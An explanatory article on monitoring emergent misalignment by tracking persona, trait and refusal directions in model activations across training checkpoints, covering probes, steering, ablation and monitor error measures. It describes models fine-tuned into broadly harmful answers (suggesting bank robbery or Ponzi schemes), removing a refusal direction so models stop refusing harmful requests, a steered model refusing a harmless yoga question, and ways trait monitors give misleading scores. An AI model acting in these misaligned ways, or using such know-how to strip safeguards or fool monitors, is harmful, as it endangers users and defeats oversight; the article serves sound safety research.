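# Tracking persona, trait and refusal directions across the training checkpoints of language models

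## Background: checkpoints, activations and the case for looking inside a model

A trait direction is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that is associated with a tendency in its behaviour, such as flattering the user, refusing dangerous requests or answering like a villain. Researchers compute these directions from the numbers a model produces while it processes text. Some now track them across copies of the model saved during training, hoping to detect when further training has changed how the model tends to behave. Here, a change in a model's "values" can simply mean a broad change in these tendencies. The methods do not depend on whether a model holds values in any fuller sense.

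### Training stages and checkpoints

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn a text into a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the weights over trillions of tokens to improve these predictions. It does this by lowering the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9.

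Other kinds of training usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them (for example, by checking a sum or running a program), and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely.

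*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The reasoning models then trained on about 2.3 million supervised fine-tuning examples, 200,000 preference pairs and roughly 100,000 reinforcement learning prompts. These later stages use far less data than pretraining, but behaviour changes considerably during them. On the team's safety evaluation, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 65.3 after preference training, 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 83.6 after 2,300 steps. The reinforcement learning prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category.

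A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. *OLMo* (2024), the report on an earlier model series from the same project, came with more than 500 checkpoints per model, one every 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning runs are far shorter, and researchers sample them more finely. For example, in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) took a measurement every ten steps, which gave 13 checkpoints per run.

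Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r, the rank, is small, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and that in reinforcement learning it does so even at rank 1.

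LoRA and full fine-tuning can change a model's internals differently even when they perform equally well. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of the weight matrices before and after training. Singular vectors are the axes along which a matrix acts, and the leading ones are those it stretches most. Full fine-tuning left the leading vectors nearly unchanged, while LoRA at low and moderate ranks added strong new ones, called intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the originals. LoRA generally keeps models closer to their pretrained knowledge, according to the survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), but Shuttleworth and colleagues found settings of α and the learning rate at which it forgot more than full fine-tuning did. Findings about how one method changes a model's internals therefore need to be tested again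 under the other.

### Activations, directions, probes and steering

As a model processes a text, each layer computes a vector for each token, called an activation. Most work on trait directions uses activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token in Llama 3.1 8B and 3,584 in Qwen 2.5 7B, two widely used open models. A direction is a vector in the same space, scaled to length 1. Researchers usually compute a trait's direction by taking the average activation on prompts that bring out the trait and subtracting the average on prompts that bring out its opposite.

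As a small example, let the activation be h = (2, 1, 2) and the direction be d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.0. This is the projection of h on d, the score that researchers track. If the same prompt gives h′ = (3, 2, 2) at a later checkpoint, the projection is 3.4. The displacement, which is the change in projection along the fixed direction, is therefore +1.4.

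A cosine compares the angles of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths. Since h has length 3, its cosine with d is 2.0/3 = 0.67. Cosines can also compare two directions. If repeating the recipe at the later checkpoint yields (0.8, 0.6, 0), the new direction has a cosine of 0.96 with the old one, which means it has rotated by about 16 degrees. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so a cosine of 0.3 is far larger than chance would typically produce, although it would be unremarkable in three dimensions.

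A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. For example, a probe could subtract 2.7 from the projection onto d and apply the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. This probe would give the trait a probability of 0.33 for h and 0.67 for h′. Researchers can apply a probe to later checkpoints with its weights unchanged, which makes it a frozen probe, or fit new weights at each checkpoint, which makes it a refitted probe.

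Unlike projections and probes, which only read activations, steering changes them. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model generates, and checks whether the output changes. Adding 2d to h gives (3.2, 2.6, 2), whose projection is 4.0, and the later layers then work from this new activation. If the answers show more of the trait, the direction has some causal influence on it.

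### Emergent misalignment and its standard test

Much of the recent work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful or faulty examples produces broadly harmful behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. The original model's list began with freelance work and selling valuables, while the fine-tuned model's began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. OpenAI also produced the effect through reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning, by training the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded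 incorrect answers.

The standard test for misalignment comes from Betley and colleagues, and Nghiem and colleagues describe in full the version they ran at each checkpoint. The model answers 72 open-ended prompts once each, including "I feel bored" and an offer to grant it one wish. GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. The team excludes refusals, stray code and answers that score below 50 for coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of the remaining answers that score below 30 for alignment. If seven of the 72 answers are excluded and five of the other 65 score below 30, the rate is 7.7%. The team called a checkpoint dangerous if its rate was above 6%, a cut-off it chose on calibration data.

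That label is imprecise. Near the cut-off, a rate based on 72 answers has a standard error of almost three percentage points from sampling alone, so one or two answers can decide whether a checkpoint counts as dangerous. The choice of judge seems to matter less. When Nghiem and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash regrade the same answers from 36 finished runs, it disagreed with the original judge on a fair number of single answers but put every run on the same side of the cut-off. Scores also vary widely by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 depending on the question, and they drew 50 or 100 answers to each question to see the whole distribution.

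### Error measures

One can score an alarm on checkpoints labelled dangerous or safe. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous checkpoints the alarm misses, and the false positive rate is the share of safe checkpoints it flags. Nghiem and colleagues' main monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%).

Both rates depend on the alarm threshold, but the area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a monitor predicts misalignment rates of 12% and 7% for two dangerous checkpoints and 8%, 3% and 1% for three safe ones. Five of the six dangerous–safe pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. An alarm at 6% catches both dangerous checkpoints and flags one safe one. If every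 prediction were halved, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but no prediction would exceed 6%, so the alarm would miss both dangerous checkpoints. A monitor with a high AUC can therefore have a useless alarm, and this happens easily when someone applies the monitor to a new kind of training run.

### What loss curves miss and what testing costs

Training loss, which every run already logs, is not a reliable warning of misalignment. It measures how well the model fits its training data, and if the data are harmful, a low loss means the model has learned harmful behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that in most of their runs misalignment grew as training loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on a dataset of risky financial advice, and none produced a model that fitted the data equally well and was meaningfully better aligned.

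Within a single harmful dataset, the loss is therefore informative, but it also falls during healthy training runs. When Nghiem and colleagues trained a monitor on loss alone and applied it to new datasets, it missed 47.0% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 15.9% of the safe ones.

Testing behaviour directly avoids this but takes a lot of computation. One pass of the 72-question test requires 72 generated answers and 144 calls to the judge. Over 13 checkpoints, that is 936 answers and 1,872 calls, for a fine-tuning run with only 1,000 training examples. Zhang and colleagues sample more heavily and need at least 70,700 answers per model on their largest question set. Capability testing is also demanding. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that evaluation took 10 to 20% of the computing budget while they developed the recipe for their 7-billion-parameter model, and they describe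 the results as often high in variance.

Reading activations takes much less computation than a behavioural test. The monitor of Nghiem and colleagues runs 115 fixed prompts through the model, averages the activations, takes seven dot products and evaluates one small regression. The model generates no text, so no judge is needed. But the regression has to learn from labelled runs, and the team first put 624 calibration checkpoints through the behavioural test. The monitor therefore saves computation overall only if many similar runs follow.

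### The argument in four premises

OpenAI hopes that work of this kind could grow into an "early warning system" for misalignment during training. Such a system would rest on four premises:

1. Some directions in activation space stand for traits that bear on a model's values.
2. Training that changes those values moves the activations along these directions.
3. The movement shows before the behaviour changes, or at least costs less to detect.
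4. The direction measures the same thing at the later checkpoint as at the earlier one.

Steering is the most direct evidence that directions stand for traits. OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, each with its own direction. One feature in GPT-4o responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models reduced such answers, almost completely in the model trained on insecure code and less so in one trained on bad legal advice. These results show that the direction influences behaviour, but monitoring needs a direction that measures the trait. A large push along a direction may change behaviour even if the small natural variation along it is a poor measure of the trait.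 The push in this experiment was large, and the steered answers were sometimes incoherent.

All training shifts activations, so movement along a direction is a useful warning only if it distinguishes changes in values from other shifts. In a matched experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 72% as far through their space of seven traits as harmful fine-tuning did. Monitoring could also miss a change in values that none of the chosen directions covers.

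A monitor can give early warning of a change in behaviour, reduce the testing needed to detect it, or both. Lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the point at which behaviour crosses its threshold, so an alarm at step 40 and a crossing at step 60 give a lead time of +20. With that much notice, a developer can stop the run before the harm appears. A monitor with a lead time of zero gives no warning, but it can still show which checkpoints deserve the more resource-intensive test.

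The premise that the direction keeps its meaning is the easiest to overlook, because a fixed direction yields a number at every checkpoint whether or not it still tracks the trait. If it no longer does, neither a rising nor a flat score can show whether the trait has grown. In the example above, the projection rose by 1.4 while the direction turned by only 16 degrees, so the trait probably did grow. Had the direction turned by 80 degrees, the same rise would be very weak evidence about the trait. The intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found are a reason to take this possibility seriously, but they are properties of the weights and do not establish how far directions in the activations turn.

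## What a persona, trait or refusal direction represents

A direction computed from two sets of text captures whatever differs between them on average, and the researcher names it. If one set contains cruel answers and the other kind ones, the direction may reflect cruelty, but also the vocabulary of cruel answers or the instruction that produced them. Whether it represents a trait relevant to a model's values therefore depends on how researchers chose the texts and what they checked afterwards.

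### How researchers extract a direction

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, restate the procedure and apply it to evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour. It has five steps:

1. The researcher describes the trait and writes contrasting prompts, some that elicit it and some that suppress it.
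2. The model answers a set of questions under each kind of prompt. Twenty questions crossed with five phrasings of the eliciting instruction give 100 answers.
3. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and again for coherence. Only answers above a threshold on both scores remain.
4. For each remaining answer, the researcher averages the residual stream over the generated tokens at one layer. The persona vector is the mean over answers that show the trait minus the mean over answers that show its opposite, v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.
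5. The researcher picks a layer. Middle-to-late layers had steered behaviour best in earlier work, so the team used layer 16 or 20.

The vector is then tested by steering, which adds c·μ·v/‖v‖ to the activation at each generated token. Here μ is the average length of activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. With μ = 50 and c = 0.2, the added vector has length 10.

The judge in step 3 works only from the text of an answer. In the team's illustration, one evil answer advises someone who has found a neighbour's wallet to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. Averaging over such answers captures their wording as well as whatever internal state led to them. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines evil as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans out of malice". That definition includes a motive, but a filter on text can only select answers that read as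 malicious. The choice of definition also matters. The same work describes sycophancy as pleasing the user through praise and agreement, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues define it as agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. A model that warmly praises a student's essay and then corrects every error in it may count as sycophantic under the first definition but not under the second.

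Nghiem and colleagues used a shorter recipe for the seven directions in their monitor, which include honesty, corrigibility (accepting correction) and power-seeking. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that embody it and five that contradict it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They read the activation at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. This gave 150 activations per side. The recipe includes no check that the model would have followed the prompt, so an "honesty" direction could partly reflect the prompt's mention of honesty.

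The refusal direction predates both methods. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, with no system prompt about refusing. They subtracted the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones, at every layer and each formatting token after the instruction. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they chose the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else.

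Researchers also build directions from pairs of prewritten texts that differ in one respect, such as a true and a false sentence. The model only reads these texts. The format of the pairs can limit where the direction works. Arditi and colleagues describe earlier work that contrasted completions of multiple-choice questions. The resulting vector changed how often a model refused in multiple-choice tests but did not work in longer answers.

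### Wording, concept, disposition and value

A direction named "harm" might give a high score to the question "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running program. The direction may track wording, since "kill" is common in dangerous requests. It may track a concept, in which case the model has wrongly represented the request as dangerous. It may track a disposition, such as the tendency to refuse. Or it may track a value, meaning something that explains conduct across many situations. A model that gave weight to preventing harm would refuse some requests, but it would also add unrequested warnings and fully answer a worried parent's question about household poisons. Because a value can lead to refusal in one case and help in another, no single behaviour identifies it.

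Changing what a request means while keeping its form can show whether a probe detects the concept or the wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *False Sense of Security* on probes for malicious requests, which were over 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets they had learned from. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, accuracy fell from 99.5% on the originals to 20.6% on the harmless copies, so the probe labelled about four in five of them malicious. Rephrasing the harmless copies brought accuracy back to 96.0%. Questions with alarming words but innocent meanings, including the Python question, caused false alarms 40 to 80% of the time. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, mostly exceeded 95% accuracy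 on the original task.

A fitted probe uses any cue that separates its training classes. A difference of means can pick up the same cues, because it includes every average difference between the two sets. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the instruction explained the scores along a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. The researchers had read the harm direction at that token, and they stopped using this direction as a comparison for the refusal direction.

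Persona vectors can be extracted in a way that controls for the wording of the answer. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen 2.5 14B generate each answer once under a neutral prompt, then read that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The answer's tokens were identical in both readings, so its wording cannot explain the difference between them. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions, a subspace, in each of four subject areas and found an average overlap of 0.51 between them, where 1 is complete overlap and random subspaces give 0.0008. The core they shared had an overlap of only 0.18 with a core built the same way from contrasts in style. However, the wording of the prompts still differed, and a model could represent a speaker as reckless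 without being disposed to act recklessly itself.

There is direct evidence that models represent the concept of harmfulness separately from the disposition to refuse. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so a contrast between the two kinds of request mixes harmfulness with refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, accepted harmful requests had activations close to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, their activations were close to those of other accepted requests. The same contrast can therefore yield a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second.

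Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the team needed a test in which the two would have different effects. After each harmless request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction is more than a refusal signal, which would be unlikely to produce "Certainly". It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's assessment of harm, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, and steering towards refusal could therefore hide a change in that assessment.

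### What steering and ablation establish

In ablation, the counterpart of steering, the experimenter removes the activation's component along the unit direction d:

h′ = h − (d·h)d

In the earlier example, where h = (2, 1, 2) has a projection of 2.0 on d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), ablating d gives (0.8, −0.6, 2), whose projection on d is zero. Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer and token in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

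Together, these interventions show that the direction influences refusal, which a correlation could not show, but they do not establish what the direction represents. The intervention could have produced the answer about yoga by making the model represent yoga as dangerous, or by triggering a refusal for which the model then generated a reason. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger". They also introduced a selection effect by choosing the direction for its influence on refusal, and Nghiem and colleagues did the same by choosing their layer for steering strength rather than measurement accuracy.

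Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a stricter test in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), their work on preventing emergent misalignment. They compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and listed the sparse-autoencoder features that changed most. Because they regarded these changes as only correlational, they kept a feature only if steering with it could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. Penalising growth in the remaining features during fine-tuning cut misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of harmful data. With longer training, however, misalignment could return, and the evidence suggested that other features or layers had taken over. A direction may therefore pass both causal tests and still be only one of several routes to the behaviour, in which case a flat score along it does not show that the behaviour is absent.

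Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. It may have prevented misalignment by blocking much of the learning from that data, so the result does not isolate the persona's effect.

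Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether behaviour follows the smaller variations along a direction that occur without steering. They appended random tokens to eight standard questions, which left the meaning almost unchanged but altered how evil a misaligned model's answers were, often drastically. They checked whether projections onto a misalignment direction, computed as a difference of means, predicted these changes. The correlation was 0.69 in one model, 0.34 in another and −0.06 in a third. A direction fitted to predict evil answers did better, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75. The activations therefore contained at least some of the information, but the difference-of-means direction did not reliably capture it.

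The directions also overlap, so seven scores are not seven independent pieces of evidence. In Nghiem and colleagues' models, directions for desirable traits had cosines of −0.20 to −0.45 with directions for undesirable ones. At a cosine of −0.45, an activation that moves 10 units along a power-seeking direction loses 4.5 units on the desirable trait's score, even if nothing specific to that trait has changed. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that overlap also affects training, because strengthening one feature strengthens harmful features close to it. If so, some of the joint movement in scores is real and some is an artefact of measurement, and the two cannot be separated using projections alone.

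### Whether misaligned models share a direction

If every misaligned model shifted along the same direction, that one direction could be used to detect misalignment in general. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported something close to a shared direction. They took models that had become misaligned through training on different datasets and computed a misalignment direction in each, again by a difference of means. According to Li and colleagues, the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8, and intervening on such a direction could induce or reduce misalignment. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found that the weight updates from different harmful datasets also had relatively high cosines with one another.

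Soligo and colleagues used only datasets of bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. Li and colleagues reproduced the agreement between directions from different bad-advice datasets, but found that it did not extend to insecure code. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the cosine between the directions from medical and financial advice averaged 0.77, while the cosine between those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Format accounts for part of this gap. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code and kept its content, the new direction in Qwen 2.5 32B had a cosine of only 0.46 with the one from the original advice.

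The mismatch also showed in behaviour. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. These results suggest that a "misalignment direction" strongly reflects the data that produced it, so a monitor built from a model trained on bad advice may fail on one trained on insecure code.

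### Personas, and whether they carry values

Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic give the most developed argument for linking trait directions to values in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. Later training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. Each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. A programmer who adds security holes to code without being asked is probably malicious or careless in other matters, so training on such code shifts the Assistant towards a character who also behaves badly elsewhere.

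This account explains why models trained on the same insecure code do not become broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples explicitly asks for it. Supplying the code then suggests obedience rather than malice. The account also fits OpenAI's finding that the feature controlling misalignment in GPT-4o responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. If the account is right, a persona vector measures a trait of the character the model is simulating, and these traits include the character's values.

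At least one result doesn't fit this account. Nadaf fine-tuned some Qwen 2.5 14B models on insecure code and others on the same code presented as teaching material. The teaching version should imply a more benign author, so the account predicts that it would cause less misalignment. If anything, it caused more. Models trained on it gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for those trained on the original version. This is only modest evidence against the account, because misalignment is weak in a model of this size.

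Li and colleagues argue more directly that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona, because an evil character should be evil on most topics. Their fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions that lay closer to the training data in the original model's activation space. In four models trained on insecure code, the correlation between distance and evil scores averaged −0.75. When the researchers instead told the original models to be evil, it averaged −0.08. But the correlation under evil prompts varied widely between models, and was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo. Fine-tuning Olmo gave −0.65, so in that model a prompted persona showed nearly the same dependence on distance as a misaligned model.

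Part of the disagreement is about what "persona" means. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that the term has no precise definition for language models and that researchers use it interchangeably with trait, role and character. They apply it to a single disposition, such as being impolite. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses similar methods to compute vectors for 275 roles, including editor, jester and oracle. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves the term for a stable profile that can be recognised again, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, and notes that many characters a model can play may not qualify. By that standard, high evil scores on questions similar to the training data are not enough to establish a persona, and a single persona vector gives at most one coordinate of a persona. Evidence for a value would have to show that it is stable across situations, which none of the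 extraction procedures tests.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a system's behaviour its persona explains. They discuss one view in which the model is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to the characters, and another in which the model has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant. An intermediate possibility is that training might create a simple mechanism that selects whichever persona keeps users engaged. The system would then pursue engagement even though no persona had that goal, and no direction for a persona's traits would represent it. They also report a preference outside the Assistant's replies. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a probability exercise and a plan to poison a city's water, it gave the outcome leading to the exercise an 88% probability and the other 1%. Over many such cases, the pretrained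 model behind it stayed near even odds. Marks and colleagues caution that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case the interpretability evidence would make the persona account look better supported than it is.

### A model that recognises harm but refuses less

Suppose further training widens the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the harmfulness direction from 3.0 to 4.5, but shrinks the gap along the refusal direction from 3.0 to 1.0. The model now refuses 20% of harmful requests instead of 95%. These figures are invented, but Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in models retrained to accept harmful instructions, where the internal harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged.

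Suppose a developer defines a refusal direction as the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the instruction. The developer would see the score rise as refusals fell, and might conclude that the model had become safer. To test whether the rise reflects better recognition of harm, the developer could repeat the measurement on harmless copies of the requests that have the same grammar and final token. If the gap between the originals and the copies has also grown, wording probably doesn't explain the rise. Asking the model whether a request could cause harm provides a second check.

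The fall in refusals is a change of disposition, and several values could explain it. The developer may have trained the model to serve toxicologists, who need frank answers about poisons. The model may have learned to do whatever a user asks. Or it may have become malicious, in which case recognising harm better makes it more dangerous. All three would produce the same two scores, but the model's behaviour would differ in other situations. For example, a malicious model might recommend something harmful to a user who wanted ordinary advice, or fail to warn a user who is about to get hurt by accident.

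Adding another trait direction may not distinguish a model that has learned to obey every user from one that has become malicious. For harmlessness, Nghiem and colleagues contrasted prompts telling the model that it was a safe, responsible AI with prompts telling it that it had no safety constraints. Either model's activations could shift towards those produced by the second set of prompts, which would lower its harmlessness score.

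## Movement along a direction and movement of the direction itself

A direction that measures a trait well at one checkpoint may give misleading scores at the next. Training can move the activations along the direction and can also rotate the direction itself, and a single score can mix these effects with several others.

### What can change between two checkpoints

Suppose a developer runs the same texts, some that show a trait and some that do not, through checkpoint 0 and a later checkpoint k. At any one layer, six things can change:

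1. The activations may move along the original direction d₀. This displacement, (hₖ − h₀)·d₀, is what a frozen direction measures.
2. The direction may rotate. Repeating the extraction at checkpoint k then yields a new direction dₖ at an angle to d₀.
3. All activations may shift by the same vector b, whatever the text, so that hₖ = h₀ + b. This common offset changes every score by b·d₀. It leaves the difference between the two groups of texts intact, so it does not rotate the direction.
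4. The activations may change scale, so that hₖ = a·h₀. Every score, and every gap between scores, changes by the factor a, while the angles stay the same.
5. The distinction may fade, because the averages of the two groups move closer together or because the activations within each group spread out. In the extreme case, no direction separates the groups.
6. Later layers may respond differently to the direction, even if the activations at this layer have not changed.

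Several of these usually happen at once. An offset and a change of scale can both produce displacement, so displacement alone does not reveal its cause.

Fine-tuning on narrow data can produce a strong common offset. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The average difference reflected the content of the fine-tuning data, even though the samples were unrelated to it. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice made the model write about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke. An offset like this could raise a recklessness score on every prompt, including prompts about gardening. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed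 most of the offset.

An offset can carry part of the change in behaviour. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) took the mean activation of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, subtracted that of the base model on the same prompts, and added the difference back to the base model at one layer. The base model then followed biasing cues in its prompts 87% of the time, compared with 18% without the addition and 18% with a random vector of similar length. If a model became more malicious on every topic, that change might also appear as an offset. Subtracting the offset at each checkpoint would make the scores easier to compare, but it could remove the change the developer is looking for. The monitor of Nghiem and colleagues keeps the offset, because it averages the displacement over 115 neutral prompts and so largely measures the displacement they have in common.

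A frozen probe loses accuracy if the direction rotates or if the distinction fades, and refitting the probe can show which happened. If a probe fitted at checkpoint k regains the lost accuracy, the distinction is still there and only its direction has changed. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that refitting recovered most of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

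Projections do not show changes in how later layers use a direction, so detecting these changes requires an intervention. One measure, from *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), is the size of the change that adding the direction at one layer causes at a later layer, divided by the size of the activation there. If adding the same vector changed the later activation by 10% at checkpoint 0 and by 3% at checkpoint k, the layers in between would have become less sensitive to it. This ratio measures the size of the response but not its content, so the developer would also have to compare steered answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this by adding the same persona vectors to Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training, and the evil and sycophantic vectors had less effect from preference training onwards. Later layers may have come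 to use these directions less, but the directions may also have rotated. Steering again with vectors extracted from the later model would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Splitting a change in the score

With a frozen direction, the score at checkpoint k is hₖ·d₀. With a refitted direction, it is hₖ·dₖ, so its change since checkpoint 0 is hₖ·dₖ − h₀·d₀. Adding and subtracting hₖ·d₀ splits this change into two parts:

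hₖ·dₖ − h₀·d₀ = (hₖ − h₀)·d₀ + hₖ·(dₖ − d₀)

The term (hₖ − h₀)·d₀ is the displacement along the original direction. The term hₖ·(dₖ − d₀) is the contribution of the rotation.

Suppose h₀ = (2, 1), hₖ = (3, 1.5) and d₀ = (1, 0), and dₖ is d₀ turned by 30 degrees towards the second axis, which gives (0.87, 0.50). The projection onto the frozen direction d₀ is 2.00 at checkpoint 0 and 3.00 at checkpoint k, a change of +1.00. The projection onto the refitted direction dₖ at checkpoint k is 3 × 0.87 + 1.5 × 0.50 = 3.35, a change of +1.35, of which 0.35 comes from the rotation.

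If the direction had turned by 30 degrees the other way, to (0.87, −0.50), the refitted score would have fallen by 0.15, to 1.85, while the frozen score would still have risen by 1.00. Two developers studying the same checkpoints could therefore disagree about whether the trait had grown if one used the frozen score and the other used the refitted score.

The figure of 0.35 also depends on the convention of measuring the displacement along the old direction, d₀. It is equally valid to measure it along the new direction, which gives (hₖ − h₀)·dₖ = 1.12 and leaves 0.23 for the rotation. The two splits differ by 0.12 because the activations and the direction both moved, and no calculation can assign that part to only one of them. An advantage of using d₀ is that the displacement term equals the change a frozen direction would show.

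A more serious difficulty is that the rotation term uses the whole activation, including parts unrelated to the trait. If both activations had an extra 20 in their second coordinate, making them (2, 21) and (3, 21.5), the frozen score would still rise by 1.00, but the refitted score would rise by 11.35. Subtracting the average activation on a fixed set of reference texts at each checkpoint before projecting corrects this. It also removes any offset that the reference texts share with the other texts, which causes the loss of evidence described above.

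Limiting movement along a direction during training may also limit how much the direction itself rotates. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), penalizing changes in the projections onto the refusal direction typically reduced how much that direction drifted.

### Comparable rankings and comparable levels

Scores from different checkpoints can be comparable in two senses. Rankings are comparable if, within each checkpoint, the direction gives higher scores to inputs that show the trait than to inputs that do not, which AUC tests. Levels are comparable if a given score, such as 4, represents the same amount of the trait at checkpoint k as at checkpoint 0. Tracking a trait over training requires comparable levels, which AUC does not test because it only compares scores from the same checkpoint.

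Suppose two harmless requests score 1 and 2, two harmful ones score 4 and 5, and an alarm sounds at scores of 3 or higher. Further training then adds 3 to every score. The harmless requests now score 4 and 5, as the harmful ones did before, and the harmful ones score 7 and 8. The AUC is 1 at both checkpoints, but the average score has risen from 3 to 6 and the alarm now sounds for all four requests.

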